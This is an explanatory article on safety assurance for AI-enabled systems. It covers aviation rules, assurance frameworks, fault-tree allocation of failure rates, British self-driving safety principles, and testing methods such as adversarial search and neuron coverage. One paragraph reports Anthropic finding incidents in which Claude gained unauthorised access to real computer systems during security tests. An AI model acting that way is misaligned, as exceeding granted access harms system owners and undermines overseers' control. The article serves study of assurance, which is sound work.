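# Safety assurance for AI-enabled systems: how evidence is collected, analysed and assessed against safety objectives

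## What safety assurance is and how it differs from testing

Safety assurance is the continuing process by which an organisation collects, analyses and assesses information to establish that its risk controls work and that it meets its safety objectives. Industries in which a failure can kill people, such as civil aviation and nuclear power, have long practised it. Regulators and engineers now want to extend it to AI-enabled systems, which are whole products or services, such as vehicles or medical devices, in which AI performs at least one function. The AI is usually a machine-learning component, whose behaviour comes from data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. Such components are hard to assure, and much of the research concerns what could replace the evidence available for conventional software.

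### The aviation definition and its loop

US aviation law covers safety assurance in Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published online as eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015). Part 5 requires airlines, charter operators and many aircraft manufacturers to run a safety management system, an organisation-wide set of procedures for managing risk. (Existing commuter and charter operators have until 28 May 2027 to comply.) Section 5.3 defines safety assurance as the processes within that system that "function systematically to ensure the performance and effectiveness of safety risk controls". These processes must also collect, analyse and assess information to ensure that the organisation meets or exceeds its safety objectives.

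The section also defines the terms this definition relies on. A hazard is a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident or incident. Risk combines the likelihood of a hazard's effect with its predicted severity. A risk control is a means of reducing or eliminating the effects of hazards, and a safety objective is a measurable goal related to safety. For an airline concerned about aircraft landing too fast on wet runways, the wet runway is a hazard, a rule that pilots must abandon any approach above a certain speed is a risk control, and "fewer than two overspeed landings in every 10,000" could be a safety objective.

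Assurance is one of four parts of the management system. Safety policy sets the objectives and names the people accountable for them, including an "accountable executive" who controls the money and the staff. Safety risk management describes the system, identifies hazards, assesses their risks and designs controls. Safety promotion covers training and communication. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), applies the same four parts to itself in an internal order, *Safety Management System* (2020), which ties them to the international standards in Annex 19 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation.

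Risk management and assurance are easy to confuse because both deal with hazards and controls. In risk management, the organisation must predict whether a risk will be acceptable with a proposed control before it introduces that control. Assurance compares the prediction with what happens in operation.

Sections 5.71 to 5.75 set out the requirements for safety assurance. Under section 5.71, the organisation must acquire data by, at a minimum, monitoring its operations, watching the surrounding environment for changes, auditing and evaluating its processes, and investigating accidents, incidents, reports of non-compliance and hazard warnings from outside. The minimum also includes a confidential system through which employees can report problems without fear of reprisal. The organisation must then analyse the data, though the rule prescribes no method. Section 5.73 requires it to assess its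 safety performance against its objectives, with reviews by the accountable executive, and section 5.75 requires it to correct any deficiencies it finds.

The next step depends on what the assessment finds. If an audit at the airline shows that pilots are ignoring the speed rule, the rule itself may be sound, and the remedy is to get pilots to follow it. If pilots follow the rule and aircraft still run off wet runways, the control is ineffective, and under section 5.73 the airline must return to risk management to analyse the system again and devise a better control. It must do the same when it discovers a new hazard. A flowchart on the FAA's web page *Safety Management System* makes the same distinction, with non-conformance leading to corrective action and a potential hazard or ineffective control leading back to system analysis. Once the new control is in operation, the airline starts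 collecting data again. It must keep its assurance records for at least five years.

### The process and the grounds for confidence

People also use "assurance" for what the process yields. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of the US Department of Defense, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, separates the two meanings. It defines assurance as the "grounds for sufficient confidence" that an AI system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. It calls the work that produces those grounds the AI assurance process.

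An organisation can carry out the assurance process diligently and find strong reasons to withdraw the system. Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the main claim about it and have accepted the argument for that claim. Whether a system is assured therefore depends partly on who the stakeholders are and how much they demand. The framework itself sets no threshold for performance or risk.

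Other definitions differ in scope. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* applies the term to a product, whereas Part 5 applies it to the running of an organisation. In the roadmap, safety assurance covers all the activities and documents that justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable, and the designer of an aircraft system has to supply that justification. The roadmap leaves out ethics except where it affects safety, as it would if a device that monitors pilots' health worked better for some ethnic groups than for others. Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021) define assurance much more broadly in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, requiring outcomes that are ethical, unbiased, fair and explainable to a layperson. They also remark that the word "assurance" has rarely been applied to conventional software. That is hard to reconcile with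 aviation, where engineers assign "design assurance levels" to software according to how much harm its failure could do.

The defence framework is the most explicit of these about what an organisation would do with an AI system. It has three phases, illustrated here with a small driverless shuttle bus that uses a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians.

In the first phase, *prepare for assurance*, the developers describe the need, document the system and its foreseeable misuse, and record which parts use AI and what data went into them. They define the claims that stakeholders must be able to believe, and decide what evidence would support each claim and who will review it. For the shuttle, they would have to state the environment and uses for which they claim safety, which the vehicle industry calls the "operational design domain". These might be dry roads, daylight, a top speed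 of 20 kilometres an hour and one model of camera. Before anyone rides in the shuttle, the developers also write down how they will monitor it later.

The second phase, *establish assurance*, is a cycle. Assessors plan an assessment, carry it out and analyse the results. Developers then make improvements and check that each one is in place and has solved the problem. Reviewers examine the resulting argument and evidence, known as an assurance case or safety case, and the cycle continues until the responsible people accept the case. Kapusta and colleagues use "assessment" to cover tests, experiments, surveys, analyses, audits, inspections and simulations, so testing is one source of evidence among several.

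The third phase, *maintain assurance*, lasts as long as the system is in use. The operator monitors the system's performance and surroundings, gathers complaints and incident reports, and controls which versions of the software are running. The operator also reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when signs of an unforeseen risk appear. Any of these activities can send the system back to an earlier phase. The process resembles the one in Part 5, but it applies to an AI system instead of an airline.

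One argument for such a broad process is that specialists working separately can each approve an unsafe system. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers look for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither group notices that a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously. The argument is plausible, but Kapusta and colleagues report no trial of the framework and concede that practical use will need more detailed guidance.

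### Why learned behaviour is a special problem

Engineers of conventional safety-critical software work from written requirements. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA researcher Alwyn Goodloe describes this process for civil aircraft. Engineers use the requirements and hazard analyses to write a specification, which states precisely what output each input must produce. They then turn the specification into a design and the design into code, and at every step they must be able to trace their work back to the requirements. Tests must then show that the software does what the requirements state, does nothing else, and tolerates the faults that the safety analysis identified. For the most critical software, tests must also exercise every possible outcome of every decision in the code.

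A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights. In supervised learning, the most common method, developers start from labelled examples, such as street images with the pedestrians marked. They give the weights starting values and run the examples through the network, and an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels. The developers then measure how often the network is right on examples they kept out of the training. A high score suggests that the network generalises, meaning it gives the right output for inputs outside its training data. But nothing defines exactly how it will respond to such inputs, so, as Goodloe points out, the score can support only a statistical argument.

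No one writes down what a pedestrian looks like at any stage. Goodloe gives the example of a developer who may have gigabytes of labelled bird photographs but still no specification of a hummingbird. Designers therefore cannot derive the network's weights from a requirement or trace them back to one, because a large network consists of thousands of numbers or more used in basic arithmetic. In the words of the FAA roadmap, "those links are broken". Counting the branches covered by tests is no longer useful either. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper by the industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer for the European Rotorcraft Forum of September 2025, explains that a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage because every unit takes some part in every calculation.

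These problems weaken the conventional approach, but engineers can still use it when they already know how to build a function by ordinary means, because they can write a specification and check the network against it. Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, a system that warns of mid-air collisions and recommends manoeuvres. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the avionics company Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins had to document the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. It deliberately chose an easy case, in which the network only gives advice and a pilot decides. Detecting pedestrians is harder, because no good conventional solution exists and the data set is the only specification.

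Standards for machine learning are still being developed. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected ED-324, the joint European and American aviation standard, in mid-2026, and only for functions at the lower assurance levels C and D. EUROCAE, the European standards body, lists it as a draft on its *WG-114* working group page, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

### What a passed test leaves open

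Suppose the shuttle's network passes its test because it misses one in 100 pedestrians in the held-back images, which is within the developer's target. All of those images were taken in dry weather. Three things happen over the following year.

The supplier discontinues the camera, and the replacement renders shadows darker. The network is unchanged, but the images it receives now differ from those the developer used to measure its performance. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those in its training or test data.

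Suppose that autumn brings rain, in which the network misses ten in every 100 pedestrians, and that a third of the pedestrians on its route now appear in rain. Its overall miss rate is then two-thirds of 1 per cent plus one-third of 10 per cent, or 4 per cent, four times the figure in the test report. The rate has risen because the operational profile, the probability distribution that describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, has changed. No engineer made a change that would prompt a new test, so the operator will learn of the problem only by monitoring the weather and the shuttle's performance, or from an accident.

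Finally, an engineer moves the network to a cheaper processor. European guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, requires the hardware and software that run a certified network to stay consistent with those the developer validated. Any change requires an analysis of which assurance objectives the developer must reassess, and the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. Retraining produces a different network. The FAA roadmap requires fresh assurance for each new version of what it calls "learned AI", which stays fixed in use. Nobody can qualify every version of what it calls "learning AI" in advance, because it keeps changing in operation, and the agency treats this as a research problem. Even for fixed networks, data from use can reveal faults quickly, but the need to assure each update limits how fast a developer can release a repair.

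The original test result remains correct after all three changes, because it records only how one network performed on one set of images on one day. The table compares this kind of test with assurance.

| | One-off test | Safety assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this version give acceptable outputs on these inputs? | Do the risk controls work, and does the organisation meet its safety objectives? |
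| Scope | Usually a model or a single function | The whole system, its operators and its surroundings |
| Timing | A fixed date | From early design to retirement |
| Output | A score, a pass or a list of failures | A justified decision to operate, restrict, change or withdraw the system, with records |
| What triggers a repeat | Nothing, unless someone orders one | A set interval, a major change, an incident, a new hazard or an ineffective control |

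The developer could have narrowed the gap with better tests, for example by including rain. But tests have different purposes. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish debug testing, which aims to find as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which aims to estimate how often failures will occur. Debug testing can produce a long list of failures without showing whether passengers will encounter one every day or once in a century. Assessment testing estimates this frequency, but the estimate depends on an operational profile that may be wrong or out of date.

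Much debug testing looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the model errs, although a person would judge both versions the same. A few altered pixels, invisible to a passenger, might make the shuttle's network miss a pedestrian. A model is robust if small changes to an input do not change its answer. Definitions of robustness measure "small" differently, but Dong and colleagues find that they all share this idea. Robustness gives limited protection against distribution shift. Heavy rain alters an image far more than a few changed pixels would, so a network that is robust around every test image can still fail in heavy rain.

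Because of such uncertainties, Dong and colleagues argue that claims about learned components have to be probabilistic. They attribute this to the "apparent non-determinism" of machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that it responds consistently to similar inputs. The two positions are compatible because the first refers only to apparent non-determinism. The shuttle's network can perform exactly the same calculation every time while its developer remains uncertain about which images it will receive and how it will respond to untested ones.

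### Five kinds of work on a learned component

Xiaowei Huang (2022), in *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, proposed a way of organising the technical work that bears on these uncertainties. Huang is a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool and a co-author of the paper by Dong and colleagues. The scheme, from a talk of 26 October 2022, has five parts, whose initials spell FEVER:

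- **Falsification** is the search for inputs or situations in which a model, or the process that trained it, fails.
- **Explanation** gives an account of what in the input or the model produced an output, so that people can check whether a correct answer has a sound basis.
- **Verification** establishes whether a model satisfies a stated property, ideally by proving that no input in a given region can cause an error.
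- **Enhancement** changes the training or the model so that it satisfies a property better.
- **Reliability** is the probability that software will operate without failure for a stated period in a stated environment.

Huang's 2022 slides put the aviation definition of safety assurance under reliability, as though assurance were mainly a matter of estimating failure rates. *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, a later set of slides by Huang, puts the definition after all five parts and introduces it as what connects them. The later arrangement fits the aviation rule better. Falsification, for instance, can expose a new hazard, and a reliability estimate can show whether performance meets an objective. Enhancement fits less well because it alters the system, which makes it more like a risk control than evidence. In both talks, Huang concluded that no single method is enough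 to certify deep learning, and that the connections between the five parts need as much work as the parts themselves.

Huang's slides reproduce the legal definition almost word for word, but they omit the phrase that places the processes "within the SMS" (safety management system). Under Part 5, the SMS includes the confidential reports, the accountable executive and the duty to return to risk management when a control fails. The scheme's five technical parts include none of these, so a developer who adopts it has to provide them separately.

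## How safety objectives become claims that evidence can test

Evidence of any of these five kinds has to bear on a definite claim, and "this vehicle is acceptably safe" is too vague for a test to support or refute. Engineers first have to break it down, step by step, into claims about single components, such as a limit on how often a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) may mislabel a pipeline. Dong and colleagues work through most of the steps for an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects offshore pipelines and power cables. They ran the vehicle only in simulation, in a virtual wave tank holding six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a docking cage.

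The first step is to replace the loose claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with a set of requirements, and to count the vehicle as acceptably safe if it meets all of them. This needs a separate argument that the requirements are clear enough to check, cover every danger identified in the hazard analysis, the standards and the law, and are strict enough under an accepted rule about risk. A vehicle could meet every requirement in a poor set and still be dangerous, so reviewers need to examine the requirements as closely as the test results.

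The list of required properties starts from what people want from a mission. A wind farm's owner cares mostly about the cables, the inspection company also worries about its vehicle, and a regulator may think first of the environment. Dong and colleagues concentrate on four properties: the vehicle should recognise every asset it was sent to inspect, avoid collisions, stay at least a set distance from any asset it has recognised, and dock safely. The safe-distance property best shows how a requirement on the vehicle becomes a requirement on the camera's classifier.

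### From a guide word to a failure rate

The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which is based on the theory that accidents begin when a system deviates from what its designers intended. Experts from several disciplines go through the system item by item and apply a fixed list of guide words, such as "too much", "too little" and "no". For each combination of item and guide word, they ask what could cause the deviation, what would follow from it, and what would prevent or reduce the harm.

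In the underwater vehicle, the items include data flows between software modules, such as the one from object detection to the module that avoids obstacles and plans the path. The data could arrive "too late", or there could be "no value" or a "wrong value". For "wrong value", the study lists misclassification as the cause, and the consequences include erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to assets and a collision. As mitigations, it proposes acoustic guidance and keeping the maximum safe distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain. It also proposes a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, which is already a requirement on the machine-learning component, though it has no number yet. Mitigations can create new properties to protect, so the team repeats the study until the list stops changing.

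One deviation in a HAZOP table may have several causes and several consequences, so the table cannot be converted directly into a calculation. Dong and colleagues therefore draw event chains, each of which follows one cause through the system to one consequence. Here the chain starts when the classifier mislabels an asset. The wrong label passes to the path planner, which may place the next waypoint too near the asset. The control software then uses the thrusters to move the vehicle towards that waypoint until it is closer to the asset than the safe distance.

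A fault tree joins the chains that end in the same event. That event is at the top, the basic failures of components are at the bottom, and logic gates connect them. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if everything below it fails, whereas an OR gate does so if any one thing below it fails. Engineers can work up the tree to calculate how likely the top event is, or start with a tolerable likelihood for that event and work down to find how often each component can be allowed to fail.

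This example uses illustrative numbers and a far simpler tree than the published one. Suppose the vehicle may come too close to an asset in at most 1 in 100,000 encounters. It has a sonar and a camera, and it loses its safe distance only if the sonar and the camera's classifier both fail in the same encounter, so an AND gate joins the two failures in the tree. The sonar misses 1 asset in 100. If the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely, their probabilities multiply. The classifier may then fail in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, because 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

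Now suppose that murky water blinds both sensors together in 5 encounters per million. This event reaches the top through an OR gate, so it takes up half of the total allowance of 10 per million and leaves 5 per million for coincidental failures. Dividing that by the sonar's miss rate of 1 in 100 gives the classifier a limit of 1 in 2,000. In general, if *T* is the target, *b* the rate at which one cause blinds both sensors and *s* the sonar's own miss rate, the classifier's limit is (*T* − *b*) / *s*.

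| Sonar misses | Murky water blinds both | Classifier may fail in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Never | 1 encounter in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 encounters per million | 1 encounter in 2,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 5 encounters per million | 1 encounter in 4,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 encounters per million | No encounters at all |

A developer who overlooked the murky water would build a classifier that fails 1 time in 1,000. Each sensor would pass its own test, but the vehicle would come too close in 15 encounters per million, 50% more than the target allows. In the last row, no achievable classifier is good enough, and the money would be better spent on a different kind of sensor or on keeping the vehicle out of murky water. Dong and colleagues expect engineers to try many such allocations, and to retrain the classifier several times, before they find an allocation that every component can meet.

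The figure of 1 in 2,000 needs further refinement before it can be tested. Only some errors matter for safety. Mistaking a red traffic light for green is dangerous, while mistaking a green light for red mainly causes delay. Dong and colleagues also name three other camera functions that would need their own requirements: locating an object, detecting it in time and tracking it. If all four functions shared the allowance equally, classification would get about 1 in 8,000.

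The allowance is per encounter, but a classifier's test score is usually per image, and the network in this vehicle can process up to 100 images a second. A ten-second encounter could therefore contain 1,000 images. If the network erred independently on 1 image in 2,000, it would mislabel at least one image in about 39 per cent of encounters. A path planner that acts on a single image would need a much better network than one that waits for many images to agree. Successive images also look alike, so errors would tend to come in runs. Someone has to settle these matters before estimating the classifier's failure rate, or the estimate will measure a different failure from the one in the fault tree.

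### Rules for how much risk is acceptable

Analysts can use a fault tree to divide up a safety target, but they need another way to set the target. Regulators have several rules for doing this, and Dong and colleagues describe those that researchers have borrowed for AI.

British legislation requires the risk that remains after safety measures to be "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule that industries such as nuclear energy now apply. Whether a further reduction is practicable depends on its cost and effort, so the rule sets no numerical limit. Two engineers who agree on every probability in the table above could still disagree about whether a better sonar is worth its price. The effort is also hard to judge for learned components, because nobody knows beforehand how much another round of training will help. Dong and colleagues list applying this rule to adversarial examples as an open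 problem.

French railway law requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires the makers of new medical devices to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market. These rules can yield a number where good records exist, but a great deal then depends on the choice of comparison. An undemanding comparison lowers the bar, any weakness in the older product becomes acceptable in the new one, and a system that does something new may have no fair comparison. (A fourth rule, minimum endogenous mortality, compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die.)

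Dong and colleagues think the most promising benchmark for many AI-enabled systems is the person who does the job now. Researchers have studied targets for self-driving cars that range from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer, measured in deaths per mile, and others have judged diagnostic software against doctors' performance. For the underwater vehicle, the natural comparison is with divers and the operators of remotely controlled robots, but there may be too few records of how often they come too close to a cable. Until the industry starts collecting these records, as Dong and colleagues urge, the 1 in 100,000 figure at the top of such a tree will remain a guess.

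### Great Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Where records of human performance exist, people disagree about which humans to use as the benchmark. Great Britain is now deciding this for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles and to have particular regard to it when judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Under the Act, the statement must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for the roads to be safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper dated 17 June, contains a full draft of the statement.

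The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had earlier offered three possible standards. A vehicle could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The draft takes the careful and competent driver as the minimum. The department reasons that this is stricter than the average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that nobody has defined a higher standard that an assessor could measure. A higher standard would also go beyond a planned United Nations regulation that uses the same benchmark as the draft, which the department expected to take effect in early 2027 if adopted.

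Ten principles follow, describing how vehicles should behave. For example, vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards proactively, adapt to road and weather conditions, and drive themselves only within the limits of their design. None contains a number. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. Early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results, collision rates differ between types of road, and some police forces' collision data are unreliable. Collision figures also come too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road.

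These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a collision rate, but they mean the department must rely on a judgement that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a fleet, be as safe as those drivers. This is like replacing "acceptably safe" with a list of requirements, and it could fail in the same way, because a vehicle might behave well in every situation an examiner arranges and still do badly in rare ones that no examiner thought of. The Act provides a later check by requiring the transport secretary to report every year on whether the fleet is meeting both aims. Comparing the fleet with human drivers will also be difficult, because the draft calls for data on British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, whereas ordinary collision records cover everyone.

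Some agencies are trying to define "careful and competent driver" in a way that can be tested. Britain's driving test and vehicle approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, intended first for pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining such a driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Both approaches draw on existing assessments designed for people, which may miss faults that only machines have.

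The statement is not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, the deadline given in a government press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that the government would lay the statement before it for approval in 2027, subject to the consultation's outcome. In an earlier parliamentary answer, *Driverless Vehicles* (2025), he expected the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of 2027.

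Much of the criticism came before the draft, in 80 responses to a 2025 call for evidence. The department's summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), records that some respondents found the human benchmark too low for machines that never tire, and thought it implied accepting the present number of road deaths. Others doubted that it was a standard at all, since even the case law on careless driving sets no absolute threshold. Some proposed judging the quality of the engineering before deployment and making the comparison with human drivers later, when there is enough data, which fits well with the department's own argument about evidence.

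The argument has continued in responses to the draft. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, in a response summarised by CIHT (2026), wants a measurable fall in deaths and serious injuries, not just parity with careful drivers. ITS UK, the transport technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The Institute of the Motor Industry objects that the draft has no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles, according to Salisbury (2026) in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*. A failure rate measured with a correctly aligned camera would mean little after a bad repair. When MPs debated the regulation of driverless vehicles on 25 November 2026, the minister Justin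 Madders confirmed that the rules would include continuing monitoring on the road.

### Objectives and functions that nobody can fully specify

Some of the British principles will be hard to measure however much data the government collects. One is that vehicles should be "considerate around pedestrians", cyclists and others at particular risk. An engineer could substitute a minimum passing distance or a maximum speed near a crossing and test either, but a vehicle might satisfy both and still intimidate someone crossing slowly. Respondents to the call for evidence suggested, among other figures, a reaction time below 1.6 seconds, which courts consider reasonable for a human driver. Reaction time is easy to measure, but a vehicle can react quickly and still do the wrong thing.

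For a function such as "recognise a pedestrian", it is hard to define what to count. The requirement "miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 2,000" sets a numerical limit but does not define a pedestrian. With no written specification, an assessor has to rely on the people who label the test images to decide doubtful cases, such as a child in a costume, a person half hidden by a van or a reflection in a shop window. The measured failure rate is therefore the rate at which the system disagrees with those labels.

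A correct label may also omit information the vehicle needs. In the committee debate on the bill that became the 2024 Act (Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [Lords] (First sitting) Debate* (2024)), an MP pointed out that blind people learn to keep to kerbs and corners, and doubted that automated vehicles could tell them from other pedestrians. The minister, Anthony Browne, agreed that they probably could not, and replied that the bill set out the principles only "in the abstract" and that the detail would follow from consultation. The 2026 draft lists disabled people among those at risk but does not specify what a vehicle must detect about them. MCIA, the motorcycle industry's trade body, similarly contends in *Autonomous Vehicles* that the technology still has trouble detecting mopeds and motorcycles consistently, and asks for enforceable technical requirements.

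Dong and colleagues partly make up for the missing definition by using labelled examples. In the image collections that earlier researchers studied, pictures with different true labels always differed by at least some minimum amount. An image well within that distance of a labelled pipeline can therefore count as a pipeline too, so each labelled example specifies the right answer for a small region around it. Most possible images lie outside these regions, and for them the method takes the majority label among the model's own predictions, assuming that the model is fairly good overall. An assessor most needs an independent answer in regions where the model performs really badly, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a strong one there.

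Engineers can also make safety depend less on recognition. One mitigation in the underwater study is to keep the maximum safe distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain. Engineers can specify this rule completely and test it by measuring the distance. The rule helps only if the vehicle registers uncertainty when it should, and several respondents to the British call for evidence doubted that automated vehicles can always detect when they have misinterpreted a scene.

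## Falsification: evidence from searching for failures

Once a requirement is definite enough to test, an engineer can search for cases where the system violates it, which is called falsification. If a developer claims that the underwater vehicle's classifier never mislabels a pipeline, one mislabelled pipeline refutes the claim, but a thousand correct labels do not prove it, because the next one may be wrong.

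The value of a search that finds no failures depends on how likely it was to reveal a fault that existed. If *p* is the probability an assessor gives to a particular dangerous fault before the search, and *d* is the chance that the search would reveal the fault if it were there, then the probability of the fault after a clean search is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). An assessor who starts at 50 per cent should drop to about 9 per cent if *d* is 90 per cent, but only to 44 per cent if *d* is 20 per cent. Testers rarely know *d*, and both searches produce the same report, "no failures found".

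The AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to correct a search of this kind in 2026. It was looking for past security tests in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the company later found a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. This result deserves more trust than the first because the new scan covered far more material and also found the four known incidents again, which is a small but direct check on *d*.

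A single failure disproves only a claim that the system never fails. If the requirement allows the classifier to fail in 1 encounter in 2,000, one failure is compatible with it. Testers also cannot calculate a failure rate from debug testing, because they choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble. The share of tests that fail can therefore be far higher than the share of ordinary uses that would.

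### The smallest change that alters an answer

The search for adversarial examples can be written as an optimisation problem. Huang uses one of the earliest versions, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Let *x* be an image of *n* pixel values between 0 and 1, *f* a network that gives every label a score, and *t* a wrong label that the tester has picked. The tester looks for the change *r* that solves:

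minimise ‖*r*‖₂, subject to argmaxₗ *f*ₗ(*x* + *r*) = *t* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The quantity ‖*r*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Keeping it small is a proxy for the real condition, that a person would still give the image its original label. The first constraint requires the wrong label to get the highest score, and the second requires the result to be a valid image.

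An optimisation algorithm can use the network's gradient instead of trying random changes. For every pixel, the gradient shows whether brightening or darkening it would raise the wrong label's score, and how fast. Suppose 10,000 pixels each have a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in that score. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction given by the gradient raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01.

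Szegedy and colleagues found this gap between searching and random testing in networks that classify images of handwritten digits. For every image, their search found a small change that caused a misclassification, reducing the networks' accuracy to zero. The typical change was about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet 51 per cent of them were still classified correctly. A tester who relied on random noise would have badly overestimated how well the networks withstand small changes.

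An optimiser can also get stuck and miss an adversarial example, so a failed search does not show that none exists; only a proof can. The search also covers only the kind of change the tester measures. Huang gives the example of a handwritten 0 that a network reads as a 2 after a slight distortion of its shape. A person barely notices such a distortion, but it can alter many pixel values a great deal, so a search for small pixel changes would miss it.

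### Covering the inside of a network

Adversarial search starts from particular images and examines similar ones. Testers also want to know whether the test set as a whole has gaps. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, calls for evidence about every defined operating scenario, and for test data that are separate from the learning data and give sufficient coverage. Counting the code branches that tests execute is useless for a neural network, so researchers have proposed measuring activity among its units instead.

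Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017), defined as the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If 620 of 1,000 units have done so, coverage is 62 per cent, and a program can then search for inputs that activate the other 380. The tester checks whether the network handles each new input correctly.

The Liverpool group adapted a stricter criterion from aviation software, where tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Huang describes the aim as testing how simpler features affect more complex ones, as well as whether each feature is present. One version of the criterion requires two inputs. Between the first and the second, one unit in a layer switches on or off, no other unit in that layer switches, and a unit in the next layer switches in response. The group's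 tool, DeepConcolic, runs the network on an existing input, picks a coverage goal that the input almost meets, and calculates a new input that meets it.

In *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020), Sun, Zhou and colleagues applied DeepConcolic to a complete system that tracks vehicles in aerial footage stitched together from six cameras. Each frame covers about 35 square kilometres in 12,000 × 10,000 pixels, and a new one arrives every 0.8 seconds. Neural networks detect the vehicles, and a Kalman filter, a conventional algorithm that predicts each vehicle's next position from its earlier movement, joins the detections into tracks. DeepConcolic generated altered images that made the networks err. The filter compensated for some of these errors, but others pulled the track away from the vehicle's real path. Sun and colleagues concluded that the system's behaviour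 could not be determined from the networks alone. In the fault trees described earlier, a list of misclassified images is therefore evidence about a basic event, and a tester still has to find out which errors lead to the top event.

Several groups have since tested whether higher coverage goes with finding more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural inputs in it that the network misclassified. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues modified existing adversarial attacks to increase neuron coverage. The resulting tests exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and led the network to predict a less even mix of labels.

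The best reply to critics of neuron coverage comes from a replication that mostly supports them. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) used a larger model and sharper images than an earlier critical study, and confirmed that coverage-driven methods find fewer faults than gradient-based methods. But retraining on the faults found by gradient-based methods did not repair those found by coverage-driven methods, so the two seem to reach different weaknesses. A developer may therefore still gain from running a coverage-guided tool. The failures it finds are evidence, but a coverage of 95 per cent is very weak support for a claim of safety. Other researchers have replaced neuron coverage, which counts active units, with a measure of how far the network's internal response to an input departs from its responses to the training data.

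### The likeliest path to an accident

Aircraft do not collide because of one bad input. A pilot reacts late, the other aircraft turns, a measurement is slightly off, and each event would be harmless alone. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most probable sequence of such disturbances that ends in an accident. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the disturbances at successive moments, the search maximises the sum of their log-probabilities, log *p*(*a*₁) + … + log *p*(*a*ₙ), among the sequences that end in failure. (Each probability may depend on what has already happened.)

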